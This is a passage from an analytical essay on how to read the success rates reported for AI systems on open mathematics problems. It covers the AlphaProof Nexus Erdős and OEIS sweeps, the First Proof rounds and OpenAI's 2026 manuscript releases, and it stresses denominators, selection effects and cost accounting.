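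The same system also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44 of them, or 8.9%. This list had gone through more selection. The team asked Gemini to pick 500 conjectures from 2,649 open ones, choosing those that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. A Gemini-based agent wrote the Lean statements, and the team dropped eight because of a software upgrade.

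The OEIS rate is 3.5 times the Erdős rate, although the agent was the same. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of problems. *OEIS Open* (2026), which describes a benchmark using the same 492 conjectures, notes that most have probably received little attention. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references.

### Nine statements, seven problems, four clear resolutions

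The paper's abstract describes the Erdős result as 9 of 353 "open Erdős problems", and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* repeats the description. Both numbers actually count Lean statements. Formal Conjectures splits multi-part problems into separate statements and includes variants of some problems. The nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom explain what became of each.

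| Problem | What the system settled | Status of the numbered problem |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | A variant by Tenenbaum, whose disproof also settles Erdős's question | Resolved |
| 125 | The question | Resolved |
| 152 | The question | Resolved |
| 846 | The question | Resolved |
| 741 | Both parts, one under a particular reading of "density" | Marked solved, with another reading still open |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
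| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

Problem 12 shows how the choice of unit can inflate a count. It concerns infinite sets of positive whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Part (i) asks whether such a set can have at least a fixed multiple of √N members up to every large N. Part (ii) asks whether it can have at least N^(1−ε) members up to every large N, however small ε is. Since N^(1−ε) is larger than √N when ε is below one half, a positive answer to part (ii) implies a positive answer to part (i). The system proved the two separately, so they count as two of the nine successes. The paper and The Decoder described both questions as open for 56 years. After the team shared the proofs, readers noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both.

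The difficulty in problem 741 was the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The system disproved the statement for one meaning. The team then changed the Lean statement to use upper density, and the system proved that version. A third version, with lower density, remains open. The nine results could add at most five solved problems to the public tally, because problems 12 and 138 are still open.

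Nine is the right count for measuring how often the system proves a formal statement, and four or five is the right count for how many of Erdős's questions it has resolved. Dividing four by 353 would mix two units, because the 353 statements cover fewer distinct problems. A success rate per problem would require grouping the failed statements by problem, as well as the proved ones.

### The cost of a success and the chance of repeating it

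Tsoukalas and colleagues put the inference cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. Their detailed cost figures are for successful proofs, and they acknowledge that these do not include the full cost of discovery, because the system also worked on statements it failed to prove. The figures also exclude the cost of AlphaProof, which was about $60 per problem.

The unsuccessful searches can easily dominate the total. If a success costs s on average, a failure costs f and the success rate is q, then

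cost per success, including failures = s + f × (1 − q) / q

With nine successes and 344 failures, there were about 38 failures for each proved Erdős statement. If each attempt cost $300, successful or not, the full cost is about $11,800 per proved statement. The same assumption gives about $3,400 per proved OEIS conjecture. The true figures may be higher, because a failed search ran up to the 3,000-episode limit while a successful one could stop early.

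The same problem arises when researchers compare costs between systems. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tests another system, h1, on six of the nine statements. When several attempts run in parallel and one succeeds, the paper counts the cost of the whole group. If every attempt in a group fails, the group counts toward the failure rate but not toward the average cost of a success, so the paper also reports average spending over all groups. Problem 125 has no cost per success because every h1 attempt hit Lean's time limits.

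After the sweep, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full system ten more times on each of the nine statements, with a limit of 48 hours. It proved four of them every time, but problem 125 only five times and problem 152 only once. The nine success rates add up to 7.2, so one new run under those conditions would, on average, prove about seven of the nine again, and it might also prove others that the original sweep missed. If the system's true chance on problem 152 is about one in ten, the 344 failures may well include similarly difficult problems on which it was unlucky.

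A much simpler system, with the same language model but no shared database and no AlphaProof, also solved all nine statements. But the team tested it only on these nine, which the full system had already solved, so the test could not show how many of them the simple system would have solved in a sweep of its own, or whether it would have solved problems that the full system missed. The simple system also needed many tries on problem 125. When the team divided its 100 attempts into ten groups of ten, only one group contained a success.

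Versions of the simple system with smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved none of the nine in 100 attempts per problem. The problems and most of the setup were the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of model mattered. The size of the gap is less certain, because the team had picked problems within reach of a system with the larger model.

### The Ivanisvili–Seven database

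Ivanisvili and Seven took a different approach to unreported failures by collecting volunteers' AI attempts at Erdős problems and at open questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. Their project page, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, limits submissions to the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the attempts came from GPT-5.2 Pro.

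An entry marked "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers can then add a label such as "incorrect", "partial", "plausible", "known" for a result already in the literature, or "technicality" for an answer that misses the intended question. Only "accepted" means a verified solution with a citation. Many of these categories correspond to stages of the Gemini study, so the success rate again depends on which ones count as successes. A correct proof that nobody has reviewed does not yet count as a verified success.

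Tao commended the project in the January post with his estimate of one or two per cent, but he did not say which labels he had counted as successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the estimate as the database's "actual success rates". The article opened with a new success, GPT-5.2 Pro's proof for problem 281, which Tao had called perhaps the clearest case yet of an AI solving an open problem. Someone later found an older solution to that problem too, but it used a different argument.

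The database is not strictly a sweep, because volunteers decide which problems to try and whether to submit the result, and the project's page sets no common budget or number of attempts. A volunteer might ask a model ten times and submit one answer. Still, moderate under-reporting of failures would not distort the rate much. If the true rate were 2%, and 90% of successes but only half of failures were submitted, the database would show a rate of about 3.5%, far below the 65% in the earlier example.

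### Why the rates do not form a trend

| Record | Problems | System and limit | Standard of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini study, December 2025 | All 700 Erdős problems listed as open | Aletheia, no stated cost limit | Experts judged that the answer met the intended question | 1.9%, or 0.6% for new results |
| Ivanisvili–Seven database, January 2026 | Problems that volunteers chose | Mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, no common limit | Labels from volunteer reviewers | About 1–2%, by Tao's estimate |
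| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős list, early 2026 | 353 Lean statements | Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof, 3,000 episodes | Lean proof of a statement that experts confirmed | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS list, 2026 | 492 conjectures that Gemini selected | The same agent | Lean proof, then manual review | 8.9% |

The two Google sweeps do not show a trend, because their success rates are not like for like. Aletheia could succeed by finding a proof in an old paper, while AlphaProof Nexus had to write every step in Lean. But solving one part of a problem, or a variant of it, could also count as a success for AlphaProof Nexus. The size and direction of the apparent change also depend on which Aletheia figure is used. AlphaProof Nexus's rate of 2.5%, about two months later, is about four and a half times Aletheia's 0.6% for new results and about 40% higher than its 1.9% for meaningful answers. It is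 less than a third of the 9% of Aletheia's answers that were correct on the literal statement.

Chance alone could explain the smaller rise. If the problems were random samples from larger pools, 13 successes out of 700 would be compatible with an underlying success rate of roughly 1% to 3%, and 9 out of 353 with a rate of roughly 1% to 5%. These ranges largely overlap, and they leave out the uncertainty about which answers should count.

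The two lists of problems may have differed in difficulty. Between the two sweeps, people using AI settled several easier problems from the December list, so an unchanged system might have done worse in February. But the February list contained only questions that someone had managed to state in Lean, which may have made it easier. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

A direct comparison would start with problems that both systems tried. None of the seven problems behind AlphaProof Nexus's nine results is among Aletheia's 13 successes, although Aletheia had tried at least some of them. AlphaProof Nexus, the later system, therefore proved things that Aletheia had not. But this comparison includes only problems that AlphaProof Nexus solved, so it leaves out any that only Aletheia could solve. The two systems also differed in how much work they could do on each problem, so even a fair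 comparison on shared problems would not show how much of the difference came from a better underlying model.

The OEIS conjectures come closer to a repeated measurement. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, reported in August that the best current model had settled 147 of the same 492 conjectures (30%), compared with 44 a few months earlier. Better models probably account for part of this increase, but the budget, harness and standard of success also changed. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a proof only after a manual review had found the conjecture correctly formalised and previously unproven. Adamczewski's benchmark, *OEIS Open*, uses their statements without further checks and accepts any Lean proof of a conjecture or its negation. It warns that some statements are probably wrong, so some of the 147 results may settle a faulty statement instead of the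 original conjecture. The 44 earlier proofs had also been public since May, so a newer model could have been trained on them. Comparisons between models within the benchmark avoid part of this difficulty, because every model is tested on the same statements, including the faulty ones.

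## First Proof: an open challenge and a controlled repeat

### Solved problems with unpublished solutions

An AI system may fail on an open problem because no short solution exists, and once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it in training. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians began in early 2026, avoids both difficulties by using problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) poses ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. Most were lemmas, the intermediate steps of longer papers, and many were too minor to publish on their own.

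The First Proof team tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They kept only questions that the models could restate in their own words and for which the models found no existing answer. They asked each question once, without follow-up, and the models struggled with many of the final ten. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

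Abouzaid and colleagues did not regard the list as a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme. They meant the first round as an experiment to help them design a stricter one.

### February: anyone could take part

The organisers published the ten questions with encrypted answers in early February, and released the answers about a week later, on 13 February. Anyone could use any system. The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts, but they enforced no rules and graded no solutions. The number of participants, systems and attempts therefore remained unknown.

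OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes them to several versions of an internal model that was still in training. An early version solved problems 9 and 10 over a weekend. OpenAI estimates that later versions solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

People sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them. They also passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts and published that one.

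James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, described watching the model "get tangibly smarter day by day". The model may well have improved, but the order in which the solutions arrived is weak evidence of that, because attempts and advice also increased over those days. Even an unchanged model solves more problems with more attempts, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts each version made.

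OpenAI soon lowered its count of the proofs it believed correct. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first wrote that at least six (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, the company had withdrawn its claim about problem 2, leaving "at least five". The Sociable reported the change in reverse, as a rise from five to six. The five were OpenAI's own estimate, based on expert feedback, and several other proofs were still under review. Pachocki acknowledged that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

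Google's team set itself a stricter rule on human help. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), nobody intervened while Aletheia, the agent from Google's December sweep, produced its solutions, and the experts who evaluated the solutions did not change them. But the team ran two different agents and used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. The team notes that the rules did not seem to forbid experts from choosing the best of several attempts, but that doing so could be a huge advantage. For example, if two agents each had an independent 40% chance of solving each problem, and the experts always recognised a correct proof, the combined entry would be expected to solve 64% of the problems.

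Submissions from the public involved varying amounts of human help. The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, an essay by Kolda, one of the organisers, quotes a press report that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. The project's rules did not allow mathematical input from people, but nobody could tell from a finished proof how much of it a person had suggested.

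### June: four systems that the organisers ran themselves

For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten new problems from mathematicians in a range of fields, with proofs of at most eight pages. They accepted only systems built on models that the public could use by 28 May 2026. The organisers ran the systems on servers they rented, between 28 May and 1 June. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return solutions without further interaction. The organisers set no limit on tokens but required each system to log its usage, and they published the logs.

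Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a single prompt that OpenAI supplied. The other three were university harnesses: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus (Princeton). The systems produced 39 submissions rather than 40 because ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6.

Thirty referees graded the submissions, with two or three experts on each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Each proof received one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. If a proof contained an error, referees could recommend minor revisions only if they would trust a competent mathematician's repair without checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how badly it was written or referenced.

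The scores below count the editors' final verdicts.

| System | Main base model | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 (of 9 submitted) | $3,186 | $36–951 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $189–757 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $8–16 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $61–198 |
| At least one of the four | – | 7 | $9,116 | – |

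Tao put the costs at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which is consistent with what the three harnesses cost. ChatGPT cost about $12 per problem. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much in total and passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, but it failed one that ChatGPT passed. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT and passed the same five problems. With one run of each system, these comparisons are weak evidence of what the extra money usually buys.

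### Seven out of ten is not any system's score

The headline result was that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade from at least one system. That count is accurate for the four systems as a group, but a group can score much higher than any of its members. If four systems each solve 40% of problems and their successes are independent, all four fail on a given problem with probability 0.6^4, or about 13%, so together they solve about 87%. If all four always solve the same problems, the group solves only 40%.

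The June systems averaged 42.5% over the ten problems, close to the 40% in this example. If their successes had been independent, systems with these scores would have been expected to solve about nine of the ten problems between them. They solved seven because their successes overlapped heavily. Three of them used the same main base model. Momus passed only problem 7, which every system solved. ProofCouncil passed six of the seven, all except problem 6.

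The headline count of seven solved problems was one higher than ProofCouncil's own count, two higher than ChatGPT's and six higher than Momus's. A mathematician who wanted all seven solutions would have had to pay for all four systems, at about $910 per problem, and then find the 17 passing proofs among the 39. Some of the errors were hard to find. For example, ChatGPT's proof for problem 5 misquoted a published theorem at its crucial step, and the referees judged that a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

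Adding another system to a group can never lower the number of problems the group solves, so that number tends to rise as more teams take part. The effect could have been larger in the open February round. If 50 participants had each had an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, at least one would have succeeded 92% of the time. Running a single model repeatedly has a similar effect, although its runs are often less varied than those of different systems.

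### How firm the individual scores are

Technical faults affected some scores. ProofCouncil missed problem 6 because errors from OpenAI's servers outlasted the harness's time limit. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade on that problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one. This is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best model "six or seven" of ten. ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, without which it would have scored four. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or a related software fault had corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to its model, so Momus's single pass may understate its ability.

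The choice of problems may also have favoured some systems. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the final ten, so Momus was tested only on problems that its base model had already failed to solve. The contributors had not tried GPT-5.5 Pro, the main model behind the other three systems, because they could not get access to it with a guarantee that their queries would be deleted.

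What counted as a pass also varied. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted sums always holds. Its contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10^(−46), and they suspected that the rest of the expected range was about as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for two families of values and found counterexamples for others. The referees passed this answer because they judged its mathematics correct and new, although nobody has a complete answer. Accepting only complete answers would have cut ProofCouncil's score to five and the group's to six.

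On problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a proof that the contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a closely related question. He had expected that a system might do this, and had worded the problem so that it could not simply quote his theorem. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line without citing it, and a journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission for doing so. Keeping a solution off the internet therefore stops systems from copying it, but not from adapting a published proof of a closely related result.

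Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such judgements are subjective and that experts must repeat the work for every new system. But human graders can assess mathematics that is hard to express in Lean, and they can tell a repairable error from a hopeless one. Each submission also had two or three referees, which reduced the influence of any one person, and the project published their reports so that others could check the decisions.

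The small number of problems is the greater limitation. If the ten problems were a random sample from a larger collection, five passes would be compatible with an underlying success rate from about 19% to 81%. Six passes would give a range of about 26% to 88%, so ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT could easily be chance. The score also counted every pass equally, although the problems differed greatly in difficulty. The counterexample for problem 7 took its contributors a few hours to find, while the proof for problem 6 took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort.

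### Why February and June do not form a trend

OpenAI claimed at least five correct proofs in February, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five problems in June. These similar counts do not show that progress stalled over those four months, because the June conditions were stricter. The February proofs came from an unreleased model with human advice, and some were the best of several attempts. In June, a public model answered without human advice under conditions that the organisers controlled. OpenAI's models might have improved considerably, but the problems also differed, and nobody tested either model on the other set.

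Comparing OpenAI's five with June's seven would be worse, because the five is one company's estimate of its own work and the seven is the combined score of four systems. The participants aren't comparable either, since the first group included everyone who chose to take part and the second included only four selected systems.

The organisers also changed the test in ways that could have moved scores in either direction. They raised the maximum length of the human proofs from five pages to eight, which may have made the problems harder. They also replaced informal discussion with expert grading and used newer models to screen the problems. If each list excludes problems the latest models can easily solve, scores may stay level while the models improve.

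### October: a closer comparison

The organisers ran a third round in October 2026, with ten new problems whose human proofs ran up to 12 pages. Systems again had 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model, solved seven from direct prompts. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, and Siege, Anthropic's system, solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. At least one system solved each problem, so a headline figure for all the systems combined would have been ten out of ten.

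Referees now graded correctness separately from exposition and attribution, on a scale from −1 to 1, and counted a solution as correct if it scored 0.5 or above. Wrong answers could lose points, so a system could score better by leaving a problem unanswered. Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and solved three of the others, so it solved 30% of all the problems and 60% of those it answered.

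First Proof (2026) announced that "frontier systems improved", on the grounds that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. The figure for ProofCouncil counts problem 6 as solved, although ProofCouncil never answered it. According to the published grades, ProofCouncil solved three more problems, rising from six to nine.

It is reasonable to think the systems improved, and higher spending cannot explain their higher scores, because the cost of ProofCouncil's run fell from $3,186 to $1,888 and that of OpenAI's model from $117 to $36. But a system that solves 60% of such problems would, without any change, solve at least two more in the second set of ten than in the first about a quarter of the time. The two rises are also not independent evidence, because ProofCouncil relies mainly on OpenAI's models. The October problems may also have been easier or harder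 than those in June. For similar reasons, *From Solvers to Research*, nine of whose authors worked on the UCLA harness, warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate.

Running the June systems on the October problems would distinguish the effect of better systems from the effect of easier problems. The harness code is public, so this would be possible if OpenAI still offers GPT-5.5 Pro. Web search would have to be turned off because the solutions are now online.

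## OpenAI's releases of 2026: from one result to 722 manuscripts

Outside mathematicians chose the problems and judged the answers in First Proof, but for its own announcements OpenAI decided which problems to give its models, how often to try each one and which results to publish. The headline numbers in those announcements rose from one in May to ten in August, more than 100 in September and 722 in October.

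| Date (2026) | What OpenAI announced | What it disclosed about the problems | Proofs that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | It came from "a collection of Erdős problems" | The full proof |
| 1 August | Ten results | The solved problems only | All ten, each with a Lean proof |
| 21 September | More than 100 solved open problems | No list | None |
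| 6 October | 722 manuscripts in 372 families | About 4,000 tried, published ones listed | All, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |

### May: one disproof from a collection of unknown size

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came out of an internal test. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that OpenAI had evaluated an unreleased model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but OpenAI did not say how many. One success would be a rate of 5% if the collection had 20 problems, and about 0.14% if it included all of the roughly 700 Erdős problems then unsolved.

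Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that nine mathematicians verified and explained the proof. Days after the announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Perhaps Mythos could have found one earlier if someone had asked it to. The announcement may also have helped, because people then knew which of several hundred problems to try and that the conjecture was false. Either way, the second disproof depended partly on someone choosing to try the problem.

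### August: ten results for about $2,000

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The results range from sphere packing to quantum games. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company also posted a 249-page collection of manuscripts and Lean proofs with no unproven steps. The count of ten depends on whether one counts results or problems, because the last result settles two Erdős problems, 146 and 180.

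OpenAI first claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI has since changed the claim, and its page now describes each result as resolving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. A reader who wants to know how many problems Astra fully solved therefore has to check the ten results individually.

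In the announcement, OpenAI also priced the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at about $2,000, based on what it charged for Sol, a model it already sold. The word "total" and the plural "problems" mean that the $2,000 covers all ten results, or about $200 each. The blogger Willison (2026) read it as up to $2,000 for each result, which OpenAI's wording does not support. The price seems to exclude the cost of producing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, which OpenAI describes as later steps.

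Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving. The blogger thezvi raised the same selection problem in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointing out that the ten came from a larger number of attempted problems. He added that other models had proved one of the results once it was known.

### The cost of a success and the cost of an attempt

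The missing failures matter because nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed. Suppose a team gives a model 200 problems and makes four attempts at each, at $200 per attempt. The model solves ten problems, each in one attempt out of four. The team could truthfully report any of these costs:

| What the total includes | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| The ten successful attempts | $2,000 | $200 |
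| All attempts at the ten solved problems | $8,000 | $800 |
| All attempts at all 200 problems | $160,000 | $16,000 |

OpenAI's phrase about the tokens needed to find the solutions could describe the first or second row, but not the third, which someone planning to produce ten more such results would need.

At $200 per attempt, a success costs $2,000 on average if 10% of attempts succeed and $20,000 if 1% do. The unknown success rate therefore matters at least as much as the tenfold difference between OpenAI's wording and Willison's reading of it.

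Unpublished successes have the opposite effect. OpenAI called its ten results a selection, so the model may have produced others. If the model in the example had solved 30 more problems that the team left out, the full cost per solved problem would fall from $16,000 to $4,000. The August page does not give enough information to estimate either correction.

### September: more than 100 solved problems and no list

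On 8 September, OpenAI announced that another internal model, which it had begun training on 28 August, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Liu notes that the proof covers a fluid under an external force, not the unforced version of the problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

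Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had also solved over 100 other problems, which had been open for a long time and came from most branches of the subject. The company did not name them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that some mathematicians complained they could not verify a claim without published proofs. Until October, outsiders had to rely on the company for both the number and what it counted as a solved problem.

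### October: 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and it published the results it judged significant enough.

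OpenAI's disclosure was much better than in August. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included statistics on attempted problems, compute estimates and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. According to Free Press Journal, the two exceptions were a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a class of geometric objects called CM abelian varieties. A person also edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read. Both exceptions are among the release's most prominent claims, so the figure of three hours may be least informative about the results that attracted the most attention.

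OpenAI told Scientific American that a single AI agent had produced nearly every paper in response to a single prompt. If so, the method differed greatly from the one behind the Navier–Stokes result. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes that earlier result as the work of a large swarm of agents that reportedly used millions of dollars of computing. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommended treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until people could use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

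It is also unclear who chose the 4,000 problems. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or ran against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did pose some of the problems, it may have favoured ones that suited its methods, and its success rate would not carry over to questions that mathematicians ask.

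### Lean proofs, corrections and withdrawals

Infobae reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. In October, a company representative had said that about half of the results came out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cited Retraction Watch. The share of formally verified results seems to vary by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory and found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

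OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

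Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, were withdrawn. That figure covers only the fatal errors that someone had found, so it is not an error rate. Few people can have read most of the collection carefully, since the list of abstracts alone fills about 40 pages. One mistake can also invalidate several manuscripts, so the number of withdrawals may overstate the number of separate mistakes.

Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI agent for checking proofs that he presents as one of his group's systems, found mistakes in 11 manuscripts from the release. He lists this among selected results and doesn't say how serious the mistakes were or how many manuscripts the agent checked. Without that total, the count doesn't show how common mistakes are, just as a count of AI successes doesn't show a success rate without the number of attempts. If the agent checked only those 11, the finding would suggest that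 mistakes are common, but if it checked all 722, it found mistakes in only about 1.5% of them.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. The number in the October headline would then have been much smaller, although the model and its answers would have been the same.

### Estimating the success rate

Neither 372 / 4,000 (9.3%) nor 722 / 4,000 (18%) measures the share of the 4,000 problems that the model solved.

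The 18% figure is the number of manuscripts divided by the number of problems. An alternative proof adds a manuscript without adding a solved problem, and a paper that draws out the consequences of another may do the same. The 9.3% figure, which counts families of manuscripts, is closer to the share of problems solved, but a family could cover several of OpenAI's problems or only make progress on one. Both figures include proofs that nobody has checked and leave out correct solutions that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

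Rough limits can still be set by counting a correct answer to one of the 4,000 problems as a success, and assuming that each family has one main result and no problem belongs to two families.

| Further assumption | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the main results with a Lean proof are correct, and each answers one problem | About 156 | 3.9% |
| All the families are correct, and each answers one problem | 372 | 9.3% |
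| All the manuscripts are correct, and each answers a different problem | 722 | 18% |
| OpenAI also left out many correct but minor answers | Up to about 2,000 | Up to 50% |

The last row uses a remark by Sutherland, who said that by the company's own account the unsolved problems numbered in the thousands. If that means at least 2,000, the model solved at most half, and its success rate would be between about 4% and 50%. The lower limit could fall if some of the results with Lean proofs are only partial answers.

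These are rates per problem. The rate per attempt could be lower, because a proof that came from one prompt to one agent may have been one of several attempts with the same prompt. If the model made ten attempts at every problem and solved 9.3% of them at least once, its success rate per attempt could range from about 1%, if all the problems were equally hard, to 9.3%, if it solved the same problems every time.

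The three-hour average also describes the published results. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the whole evaluation used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. If the model kept searching for six hours on the problems it couldn't solve, the figure would be about 62 hours per family. If it stopped after one hour on those problems, the figure would be about 13 hours per family. All three figures assume one attempt per problem and leave out the time people spent checking the results.

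### Why 1, 10 and 372 do not make a growth curve

The May disproof, the ten August results and the 372 October families look like very rapid growth when plotted by date. The count rose 37-fold in the 66 days between the August and October releases, doubling about every 13 days. If that had continued, a release on 26 October would have contained about 1,100 results.

OpenAI published three new results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* lists them as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, and a proof concerning the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. These three problems are far better known than most of those in the collection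 released 20 days earlier. The count fell by more than 99% between the two releases because OpenAI chose to announce a few major results instead of a large batch, not because its models had become less capable.

The start of the series is just as arbitrary. OpenAI had claimed at least five correct proofs in the February round of First Proof. Including them makes the series 5, 1, 10, 372 and 3. One reason to leave them out is that the First Proof problems already had unpublished solutions, but the apparent growth between February and May depends on that choice.

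The unit being counted also changed. The single result in May disproved a famous conjecture, the ten in August were selected results, and the 372 in October were families that could each contain several manuscripts. These three releases came from different models, so part of the increase may well reflect better models. But the more than 100 problems reported in September and the 372 families in October came from the same internal model. The reported count more than tripled in 15 days without a new generation of model, although the model may have continued to improve during training.

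A constant success rate could also have produced the whole series. At 9.3%, one success takes about 11 problems on average, ten successes take about 108, and 372 successes take 4,000. Nothing OpenAI disclosed about the sizes of its May and August evaluations rules this out. But if OpenAI had tried 4,000 equally hard problems each time, the same counts would mean the success rate rose from 0.025% to 9.3%.

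Both explanations are probably partly right. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI expanded these evaluations after its models scored too close to the maximum on its existing mathematics benchmarks for those tests to measure further gains. So OpenAI tried more problems partly because its models had improved. The expansion is therefore itself weak evidence of progress, but the 37-fold increase combines the effect of better models with the effect of trying more problems.

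### What a verified proof establishes without a denominator

Someone impressed by these releases can reply that the number of attempts doesn't matter, because one verified proof is enough to show that a model can produce one. Random guessing might answer a yes-or-no question correctly, but it will practically never produce a long, valid proof.

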